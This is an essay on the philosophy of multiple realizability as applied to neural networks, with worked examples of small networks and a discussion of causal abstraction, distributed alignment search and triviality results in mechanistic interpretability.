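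Philosophers disagree about how strict the sameness condition should be. In one experiment, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets to the brain area that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, though less well than ordinary ferrets. Levin reports that their vision was good to the extent that the hearing area had rearranged itself to resemble a visual area, so Polger and Shapiro denied that this was multiple realization. They also argued that the worse performance showed a difference in function. Godman finds this too demanding, because people's working memories also differ in performance, yet psychologists still study working memory as one thing. The objection applies equally to neural networks. Two training runs rarely reach exactly the same accuracy, so if sameness required identical performance, we would rule out nearly every case before looking inside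 the networks.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

Multiple realization seemed obvious even though real cases are hard to establish. Bechtel and Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997) that this was because philosophers had described minds in less detail than brains. These philosophers counted human hunger and octopus hunger as one state because both lead to a search for food, ignoring what each animal looks for and how, but they treated any difference between the two brains as a difference in kind. Matching detailed descriptions of brains to coarse descriptions of minds is almost bound to produce many-to-one relations.

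Bechtel and Mundale thought that most apparent cases of multiple realization would disappear if we described psychological states and brain states at the same grain. At a coarse grain, people and monkeys share both visual abilities and visual brain areas. At a fine grain, both hunger and brains differ from one person to the next. In the longer version of their article, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), they also blame philosophers for ignoring what the classifications are for, since we can ask whether two states are the same only with some purpose in mind.

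Their evidence came from the way neuroscientists map brains. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. In 1991, Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque, mostly by their connections, ultimately to understand human vision. Brain-scan researchers average results over many people. If each person used a different part of the brain for the same task, averaging would remove most of the signal.

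This is good evidence that related species have much in common, but weaker evidence about unrelated ones. Shapiro objected in 2008 that Bechtel and Mundale had compared only homologous structures, those inherited from a common ancestor. A better test would be to look for different brains with similar visual abilities. A post on The Brains Blog, *What is "the grain problem"?*, raises another difficulty. We can easily arrange psychological abilities from coarse to fine, for example from vision to colour vision to three-colour vision. The matching scale for brains is much less clear, and without one we can't tell whether two descriptions have the same grain.

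### Chess without the rules

Part of Bechtel and Mundale's argument does not depend on grain. They reasoned that if mental states were multiply realized, psychologists could ignore the brain. But psychologists have learned a great deal from neuroscience. For example, lesions in monkeys suggested that the visual system has one pathway for what an object is and another for where it is, which probably nobody would have proposed from behaviour alone. They concluded that mental states are probably not multiply realized.

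In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) reject the first premise. They hold that multiple realization supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible assumptions such as Fodor's about disjunctions, but does not support methodological autonomy. Psychologists may still learn about mental kinds by studying brains, even if mental kinds are distinct from brain kinds.

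Their example is chess. People play it with plastic pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so a pawn can't be identical with any particular sort of object. A player who knows the rules can ignore what the pawns look like. Someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game with an ordinary set would see that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. A set of coconuts might offer no such clue. Whether physical details help depends on the set in front of us and on what we already know, not on how many other sets there could be.

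The same argument works against Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who used multiple realization in 1988 to argue that neural networks might be "mere implementations" of the symbolic processes psychologists had already described, and therefore had little to teach psychologists. McGrath and Russin answer that a psychologist's description is rarely complete. If a language model uses grammatical structure, its details could still show that this structure works differently from how linguists had supposed.

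Like the person watching chess, a researcher studying a trained network has to work out the algorithm, because nobody wrote it down beforehand. The weights and activations are clues to it, even if many other networks could run it. But the example also has a limit that matters for safety research. Knowing that pawns are the short pieces in one set helps us learn the rules, which apply to every set, but it doesn't help us identify the pawns in a set that uses coconuts as pieces.

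McGrath and Russin give a separate answer to the point about grain. Suppose an artificial network performs the tasks of the human prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead involved in planning and control. To keep a one-to-one match between functions and brain areas, we would have to call part of the network a prefrontal cortex. "Prefrontal cortex" would then name a function that both brains and silicon chips realize, so multiple realization would still occur, one level down.

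### How much a function demands

Cao (2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*) considers Putnam's empirical premise much less likely to be true than it seemed, because a function restricts what can perform it.

Philosophers often imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Cao argues that neurons do much more than send electrical pulses. They also respond to chemicals that spread between cells, to signals from other kinds of brain cell, and to molecules that take part in the cell's energy supply. Timing matters too, since many mental states have to affect behaviour at the right speed. A chip that reproduced all this might have to be very like a neuron. Even colour, the standard example of an irrelevant property, may not vary freely. The greyish pink of a brain has no function, but probably no set of green materials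 could do everything a brain does.

A common output is also not enough to establish multiple realization. A chess program can show its move on a screen, speak it or push a piece, and we count all three as the same move because we can easily translate between them. Cao points out that this makes the program's answer independent of the medium, but doesn't show that the process behind the answer is.

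Cao's doubts are mainly about the whole mental life of a creature. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities in restricted conditions, and mentions neural network models of vision and hearing as relatively successful alternative realizations. Interpretability researchers mostly study narrow functions like these, so Cao's argument allows that the functions they study could have different realizers. It also suggests that fewer realizers will be possible as a network has to do more with the same parts.

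### A test for trained networks

To meet the four conditions, two trained networks must do the same thing, over a stated range of inputs and to a stated accuracy. Their mechanisms must differ under some classification that researchers have a reason to use. The difference must affect how each network gets its answers, and it must be larger than the variation among networks that we already regard as working in the same way.

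The second question is the hardest, because the test needs a classification of mechanisms. Couch objected in 2018 that scientists in one field may not agree on how to classify what they study. Interpretability is a young field, and its researchers often just list a circuit's components, such as head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that such a list may be enough to describe one model but doesn't make clear what "the same circuit" would mean in another. Four simple differences show how much depends on the classification.

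#### Two neurons swapped

Here is a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The expression max(0, z) means z if z is positive and 0 if it is not.

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2·h₂

Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, gives this:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

output = −2·h₁ + h₂

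For the input (1, 1), the activations are 2 and 1 in the first version, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. In the second version they are 1 and 2, and the output is −2 + 2 = 0. The two versions must also agree for every other input, because they add the same two terms in a different order. We have to swap the outgoing weights along with the neurons. If we swapped only the first two formulas, the output for (1, 1) would be 1 − 4 = −3.

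This difference is trivial and fails on relevance, because a neuron's number doesn't affect what the neuron does. The same is true of how attention heads are numbered within a layer.

#### Rotated activations

The "and" network of Geiger and colleagues has the hidden activations h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂ and h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂, and the output h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. If we plot each pair of activations as a point on a sheet of paper and turn the sheet 20 degrees clockwise, the activations become simply x₁ and x₂. New output weights can compensate for the turn:

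g₁ = x₁

g₂ = x₂

output = 1.28·g₁ + 0.60·g₂ − 1.8

For the input (1, 0), the original activations are 0.94 and 0.34, which add up to 1.28. The new activations are 1 and 0, which also give 1.28 after weighting, so both networks output −0.52. Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ into the original output shows that the two networks give the same output for every input.

In the rotated network, the first neuron carries only the first input, which no neuron in the original does. A researcher who describes the networks neuron by neuron would therefore report two different mechanisms, while one who looks for directions in activation space would find the same information in both, along directions that differ by 20 degrees. Since single neurons have no special role in this network, the second description is better and the difference is trivial.

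Rotations are a good reason to agree with Levin that Aizawa and Gillett's account makes multiple realization too easy. Turning the sheet changes the weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same, so Aizawa's argument about compensating differences might seem to count the rotated network as a different realization. But we could turn the sheet by any angle, and would then have to say that there are infinitely many ways of computing "and" that differ in nothing a researcher wants to explain.

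Rotating a network's activations can change what it computes. Suppose the activations are 3 and −1 and the network replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving 3 and 0. If we make a quarter turn first, the activations become 1 and 3. The rule leaves both unchanged, and turning back gives 3 and −1. So in general, no simple change to the later weights can undo the rotation. Where a network applies a nonlinear rule to each neuron, the neurons are real units of its computation. In a transformer, mainly the residual stream can be rotated freely, and even there the network's rescaling steps may need adjusting. Researchers have to measure how far separately trained networks differ by a rotation.

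#### The same steps in other layers

Suppose two 12-layer language models both answer the question "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" One identifies the country in layer 4 and the capital in layer 8. The other identifies them in layers 6 and 10.

Polger and Shapiro's *Bird Brains* (2017) discusses a closely parallel case. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, whose cells lie in layers. Birds have no neocortex, and the corresponding cells lie in ball-like clusters. The neuroscientist Harvey Karten found that the cell types and their connections are very similar in both. Although this looks like a clear case of multiple realization, Polger and Shapiro conclude that the spatial arrangement is an individual difference and that birds and mammals hear by the same kind of mechanism. By this reasoning, the two language models also work in the same way, because they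 take the same steps in the same order.

But a layer's number is less arbitrary than a neuron's, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. The first model has four layers left to use the capital, and the second has two. If a question had a third step, the first model might answer it and the second might not. Overwriting the country after layer 5 would also give different results, since the second model hasn't identified it yet. Whether this difference counts depends on the grain. It is trivial if we want to know which steps lead to the answer, but relevant if we want to intervene on those steps or predict what else the model can do.

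#### Different steps, same outputs

The first network for "exclusive or" works by counting. It adds up the inputs and corrects the total if both are 1. Another network can compare the inputs instead:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Counting: h₁, h₂ | Comparing: h₁, h₂ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
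| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer of the counting network is in the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it loses the information about which input was 1. In the comparing network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a state instead. Renumbering or rotation can't turn one pattern into the other, because neither changes which input pairs share a state.

The networks get their answers in different ways, which is more than a difference in labels. Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about mismatched grains doesn't apply either, since the table describes the shared function completely.

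A defender of Shapiro's dilemma could still say that the networks don't have quite the same function, because when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. This difference matters only if the networks might receive such inputs. If they receive only zeros and ones, they do the same job in two ways. Otherwise, a researcher who had tested all four combinations of zeros and ones would need to look at the hidden layer to foresee the disagreement.

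In these examples we can read the algorithm off the formulas. For a large network, researchers have only proposed interpretations, and it may be unclear whether two of them describe different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits, so comparing two individual circuits is not a well-defined test of equivalence. The paper proposes comparing whole families of circuits instead, and counts two interpretations as equivalent if the circuits that implement them are at least approximately equivalent. Its definition considers implementations on a single architecture, so we cannot use it directly to decide whether two models with different architectures run the same algorithm.

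## A small network that compares two pairs of objects

We can work out a network's algorithm from its formulas only when the formulas are short. Causal abstraction provides a test that doesn't require reading them. A researcher changes something inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the two still match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the test with a hand-built network of thirteen variables, small enough that we can list the realizers of each high-level variable.

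The network's task comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of circles and a pair of squares show the same relation, because the objects match within each pair. So do a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, because the objects differ within each pair. A pair of circles and a star with a triangle show different relations. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Because the task requires comparing relations rather than objects, some psychologists have argued that it requires a symbolic system, and that a neural network could not learn it in a way that generalizes to new objects.

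### The algorithm and the network

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. The obvious algorithm for the task is a causal model with seven variables. A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are the objects, each either 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

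An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, in the simplest case with a fixed value. If all four objects are 0, then B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. If we then fix B₂ at 0, C becomes 0, even though the objects in the second pair are still equal.

The network computes its answer from four inputs in three steps:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = max(0, (h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)), k₂ = max(0, (h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂))

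k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99·k₃ − 0.99·k₄)

An output of zero means that the two relations are the same, and a positive output means that they are not. These are the results for five of the sixteen possible inputs of zeros and ones:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
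| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

At least one version of the paper gives the last two output weights as +0.99 instead of −0.99. This must be an error, because the output for (1, 0, 0, 1) would be 1.98 and the network would be wrong on all four inputs in which both pairs differ. With −0.99, the network is right on all sixteen inputs. *Causal Abstraction* also uses minus signs in its formula for the larger network on which this one is based.

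### The matching condition

We need an alignment map to compare the network with the algorithm. The map assigns each high-level variable a group of low-level variables and a function from the group's values to the high-level variable's values. The groups cannot overlap. Here, each input xᵢ corresponds to Aᵢ. The pair (h₁, h₂) corresponds to B₁, which is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. The pair (h₃, h₄) corresponds to B₂ in the same way, and y corresponds to C, which is 1 if y is zero. The map leaves out the four k variables.

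Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. The functions in the map combine into a single function τ, which turns a complete state of L into a complete state of H. A second function, ω, turns an intervention on L into the corresponding intervention on H. The models match if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(Hω₍ᵢ₎)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here, Lᵢ is the low-level model after the intervention, and "Run" means computing the values of all its variables. So we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and we must end up in the same place. If τ and ω come from grouping variables in this way, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

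For example, the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives an output of 0.01, so the answer is no. If we overwrite (h₃, h₄) with (0, 1), the output falls to zero and the answer becomes yes. In the algorithm, B₁ is 0 for this input, and setting B₂ to 0 also changes the answer to yes.

This becomes an interchange intervention if we take the new state from another run of the network. We run the network on a source input, such as (0, 0, 0, 1), copy the values of h₃ and h₄, and insert them while the network processes a base input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such experiments in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If we use each of the sixteen inputs as a base and each as a source, there are 256 experiments on the first pair, and the accuracy is 100%.

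We restrict the test to states copied from real runs because the map can fail on other states. If the input is all zeros and we set (h₁, h₂) to (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the answer is no. But the map would count (1, 1) as "same" because the two values are equal, so the algorithm would predict yes. No input can produce this state, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. For constructive abstraction, Geiger and colleagues consider only interventions constrained by what happens in the model on its inputs. A variable's realizer set therefore depends partly on which inputs the network can receive.

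### Two states for "the first pair differs"

With inputs of zeros and ones, the realizer set of "the first pair differs" has two members, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first occurs when x₁ is larger and the second when x₂ is larger. But h₁ and h₂ have the same outgoing weights, so later layers use only their sum, which is 1 in both cases. The second and third rows of the table differ in h₁ and h₂ but not in anything computed from them.

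The two realizers therefore share a lower-level property, h₁ + h₂ = 1, which no other state in the realizer set of B₁ has. This isn't multiple realization, because the difference between the two states has no effect on how the network uses them and so fails Polger and Shapiro's relevance condition.

Someone could object that the two states play different functional roles, because a role includes causes as well as effects, and the states have different causes. The state (1, 0) even carries the information that the first object is the 1. But Geiger and colleagues say a state represents something only if the system uses that information to perform the task and the representation can be wrong. This network uses the information that the objects differ, but never the information about which is larger. We can make its representation of the difference wrong by overwriting (1, 0) with (0, 0).

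### The same network with larger numbers

The formulas also work for inputs other than zeros and ones. Let d₁ be the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, and d₂ the size of the difference between x₃ and x₄. Since h₁ + h₂ = d₁ and h₃ + h₄ = d₂, the whole network reduces to

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99·(d₁ + d₂))

If only the first pair differs, y is 0.01·d₁, which is positive, as it should be. If both pairs differ, y should be zero. Suppose d₁ is the larger difference. The output is then wrongly positive if

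d₁ − d₂ > 0.99·d₁ + 0.99·d₂

which simplifies to 0.01·d₁ > 1.99·d₂, or d₁ > 199·d₂. The network is therefore wrong exactly when both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, this never happens. If they can go up to 200, the network fails on (200, 0, 1, 0), for which the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The two objects in each pair differ, so the relations are the same, but the network classifies them as not the same.

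The states (1, 0) and (200, 0) for the first pair both realize "differs". They lead to the same answer when the second pair's difference is 0 or any whole number from 2 to 199. When the difference is 1, only (1, 0) leads to the right answer. A researcher who tested both states only on second pairs with differences of, say, 0 and 50 would find them interchangeable and have no reason to expect the exception.

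No other weight removes the problem. With a weight of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the network would tolerate a ratio of up to 1,999. With a weight of exactly 1, the output would always be zero, because |d₁ − d₂| is never larger than d₁ + d₂.

The original network avoids the problem by having very few inputs. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses only three shapes, each a fixed pair of numbers. These shapes form six ordered pairs in which the two shapes differ, so "the first pair differs" has six realizers. Their hidden activations add up to about 1.30, 1.58 or 1.62. The sums are no longer exactly the same, but they are much too close together to cause an error.

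A LessWrong post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a worse failure. If a model receives only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), an abstraction can attribute the output to the second input when it depends on the first, because the two always match. The mistake shows up only when the model receives a new pair of inputs. The post concludes that this points to a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as a source of mechanistic understanding.

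The equality network's abstraction is right about which neurons compare which pair, so it is not misleading in that way, but it leaves out where the comparison stops working. We could find the limit of 199 because the whole network fits into one formula, which is not true of any network that people use in practice.

### What Kim and Fodor could each say

Kim's method of functional reduction works smoothly on this network. For inputs of zeros and ones, the three steps are:

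1. Define the variable by its role. "The first pair differs" is whatever state arises when the first two inputs are unequal, and makes the answer no if the second pair is equal and yes if it is not.
2. Find what fills the role. It is a hidden state in which h₁ + h₂ = 1.
3. Explain how it does so. The first layer subtracts the inputs in both directions, so unequal inputs leave exactly one of the two neurons at 1. The second layer adds the neurons and compares the sum with that of the other pair, and the output weights turn the result into an answer.

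This fully explains the variable, and the problem with jade doesn't arise. Someone who had tested only inputs in which x₁ was larger than x₂ could safely project their results to inputs in which x₂ was larger, once they had seen that h₁ and h₂ have equal outgoing weights. (1, 0) and (0, 1) also belong to the same kind under Kim's rule that kinds depend on causal powers.

Kim's rule is harder to apply to the larger numbers. The states (1, 0) and (200, 0) have different causal powers, so by his rule they should belong to different kinds. But we can't just divide the realizers into small and large differences, because whether (200, 0) leads to the right answer depends on the second pair. It seems better to keep a positive sum as the only filler for the role and restrict the reduction to inputs for which neither difference is more than 199 times the other. The reduction is then local to a range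 of inputs as well as to a network.

A follower of Fodor could accept this arithmetic but would point out that the sum h₁ + h₂ exists only in this network, while a child or a chimpanzee might also solve the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. The generalization "if exactly one pair differs, the answer is no" doesn't refer to neurons and would be true of all three.

Fodor's account of exceptions to higher-level laws also fits the failure at 200. The two objects in each pair differ, but the network doesn't give the usual answer, even though every neuron has computed exactly the output its weights determine.

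The Fodorian could add that the state (1, 0) is too specific to cite as the cause of the network's answer, because (0, 1) would have led to the same one. *Causal Abstraction* uses a similar example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

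This is a good reason to group the two states together, but it isn't a reason to prefer the algorithm to the neurons, because "h₁ + h₂ = 1" describes the neurons and groups exactly the same states. The Fodorian's case has to rest on other systems that run the same algorithm with different realizers, and one network can't provide those. Kim's view accounts better for the exceptions. The algorithm puts (1, 0) and (200, 0) in the same class, so we can't use it to predict where the failures will be, but we can calculate the exact limit from the weights.

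### Translation

The hand-built network has a separate group of neurons for each variable of the algorithm. We shouldn't expect this of a trained network, where one neuron often contributes to several variables. The theory therefore allows a second operation, translation, which describes the same system with a different set of variables. The only requirement is that each complete state in the old variables corresponds to exactly one in the new variables, so that no information is lost.

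Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair are equal. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable corresponds to B₂, but D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the objects in the second pair are equal, so we can define B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. The circuit matches the algorithm when described in terms of D₁ and B₂.

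The match requires more elaborate interventions. To set B₁ to 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that compares only the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit really runs the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose only a minimum condition for a system to implement an algorithm, which is that the algorithm must be a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. How much translation to allow is a serious problem, because without limits almost any algorithm can match.

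A rotation is a much more limited translation. In the "and" network from the first section, suppose we copy h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). If h₁ stood for the first input, the output should now be True. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as False. After the rotation by 20 degrees, g₁ and g₂ are the two inputs. Copying g₁ from the same source makes both of them 1, and the output is 0.08, which counts as True.

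### Finding the variables in a trained network

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the equality task, representing each object by a list of random numbers. The network answered perfectly, including for objects that had not appeared in training. To find out whether it used the two-step algorithm, they introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a suitable rotation automatically:

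1. Run the network on a base input and on one or more source inputs, and record the activations of a hidden layer.
2. Rotate all these activations with the same matrix.
3. In the rotated base activations, replace the coordinates assigned to a high-level variable with those from a source.
4. Rotate the result back, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the one the algorithm predicts.
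5. Adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two answers closer, and repeat.

The weights of the network stay fixed throughout, so the search changes only the alignment map. The researchers compared the result with two maps that used individual neurons. One was the best they could find by trying groups of neighbouring neurons, and the other was the neuron-by-neuron map closest to the learned rotation. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated coordinates for each relation, the interchange intervention accuracies were:

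| Alignment map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Best groups of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Closest neuron-by-neuron map | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Guessing would give about 0.50. Even a single rotated coordinate for each relation gave 0.88 in the first layer, and two gave 0.97. A network with 32 neurons per layer reached 0.99. These figures are the best of three searches, scored on the examples used to find the rotation, so they may be slightly too high. Still, the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is large. The low figures for later layers probably aren't evidence against the algorithm, since the network may have combined the two relations by then.

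Even with high accuracy, the trained network's coordinates for "the first pair is equal" could have stored the two objects themselves, leaving a later layer to compare them. Geiger and colleagues tested this by searching within those coordinates for a second rotation that would isolate the identity of the first object. Its accuracy was about 0.51, so the network seems to have stored the relation without the objects.

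The same check gave a different result for a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In its ninth layer, they found a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation split this variable into the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. So the realizers of "entails" were pairs of stored words, and the model still had to compute the relation between them.

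The algorithm describes both networks as having an intermediate variable for a relation. In the equality network, the comparison is already complete at that point, but in the language model the variable groups many word pairs that may have nothing in common until later layers process them. The language model is closer to Fodor's account of money, and the first accuracy score couldn't distinguish the two cases.

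The search could also succeed for the wrong reason, by finding a rotation that produces the predicted answers from structure the network doesn't normally use. To test for this, the researchers ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers.

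## Untrained networks that can be matched to any algorithm

The rotation search could match the equality algorithm even to an untrained network if the hidden layer was wide enough. This is a problem for any claim that two systems realize the same algorithm, because if nearly every system realizes nearly every algorithm under some map, the claim tells us nothing about the two systems. Fodor and Kim's dispute about multiple realizability would then have no substance.

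### Rocks and walls

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a fixed set of states. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun also goes through four states, s₁ to s₄, one each minute. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. In 1992 John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of a word processor.

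David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation also depends on what the system would have done from other starting states. The map for the rock covers only the sequence that occurred, not what would have happened if the rock had started in B. Chalmers further described the states of a computation as lists of components. A separate part of the system has to realize each component, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do. A rock that merely gets warmer does not meet either requirement.

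Causal abstraction seems to meet both of Chalmers's requirements, since researchers intervene to find out what would have happened and assign separate groups of variables to separate parts of the algorithm. But it also allows translation, after which the "parts" can be coordinates that each depend on every neuron in a layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a recent theorem about such translations a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's.

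### A map that does all the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem. As in distributed alignment search, the interventions swap coordinates after translating a layer's activations, but any reversible function can take the place of the rotation. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
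2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to have a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

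Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, and every interchange intervention gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the equality task for sixteen inputs, numbered 1 to 16, and has a different hidden state for each. We want to find the variable B₁, which is 1 if the first two objects are equal. We translate the hidden state for input 1 into the coordinates (1, 1), input 2's into (2, 2), and so on. We use the first coordinate to represent B₁. It identifies the input, so we can look up whether that input's first two objects are equal.

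Copying the first coordinate from input 5 into input 2 gives (5, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can translate it back into any unused hidden state. The algorithm predicts a certain answer when B₁ comes from input 5 and everything else from input 2. By the third assumption, some hidden state makes the network give that answer, so we choose one that does. Doing this for all 240 mixed pairs gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

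The construction also works for an infinite list of inputs. Each answer has a region of hidden states that lead to it. Because activations are real numbers, that region contains more states than any list could, so we never run out of unused ones.

The map computes the algorithm's answers in advance, and the network only has to be able to produce each of them. The realizer set of "the first pair is equal" is just a list of inputs. This is a worse case than jade, because samples of jadeite at least support conclusions about other jadeite, while the inputs on this list support no conclusions about anything outside it.

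The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. So the theorem doesn't imply that a network that fails at a task implements an algorithm for it. It also doesn't imply that anyone could find the map from a limited number of examples.

### What happened in practice

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They compared three types: one that used the neurons as they are, a linear one (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and a non-linear one, which was a small reversible neural network. They scored each map on examples they had not used to train it.

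The equality-task experiments tested three algorithms on a trained network of the same size as the one in the rotation experiments. The first algorithm computes both equality relations and then compares them. The second computes only the first pair's relation as a separate step, and the third stores the first object and does everything else at the end.

They also used a language task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone but stops before naming the recipient. The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models were Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task by the end of training.

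| Network and algorithm | Neurons as they are | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained equality network, both relations | Generally the lowest | Much lower in layer 3 than in layer 1 | Near 1.00 in every layer |
| Untrained equality network, both relations | Not reported | Lower, rising as training proceeds | Over 0.80 |
| Trained equality network, first object stored | About 0.50 | About 0.50 | About 0.50 |
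| Untrained Pythia models, order of names | Not reported | Near 1.00 only after training | Near 1.00 at all four sizes |

The result for untrained language models goes beyond the theorem, because these models cannot do the task. A map can compensate because it chooses the hidden state that the model receives after the swap. The most complex map had near-perfect accuracy from the start of training, although the 410-million-parameter model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. Strangely, the two smallest models gave lower scores after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the models' activations had become too similar late in training for the map to separate.

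The third row of the table shows that perfect maps can be hard to find even when they exist. With 1,000 training examples, the non-linear map reached over 0.99 on those examples, so it could memorize them. With 1.28 million, it never got above 0.55, even on the examples it had trained on. The information required for a perfect map was probably there, because no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same hidden state. But the trained network had nearly erased the information about which objects it had compared. In the third layer, the closest states of inputs that agreed on both relations were about 45 times closer together than the closest states of inputs that did not. For the inputs themselves, the ratio was only about two.

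### One network, thousands of explanations

Flexible maps let one algorithm fit too many networks, but even very simple maps can let too many algorithms fit one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

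They first looked for circuits that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. To interpret a circuit, they divided each neuron's activations into a low range, counted as 0, and a high range, counted as 1, and asked which logic gate would produce that pattern. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms instead and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

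As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

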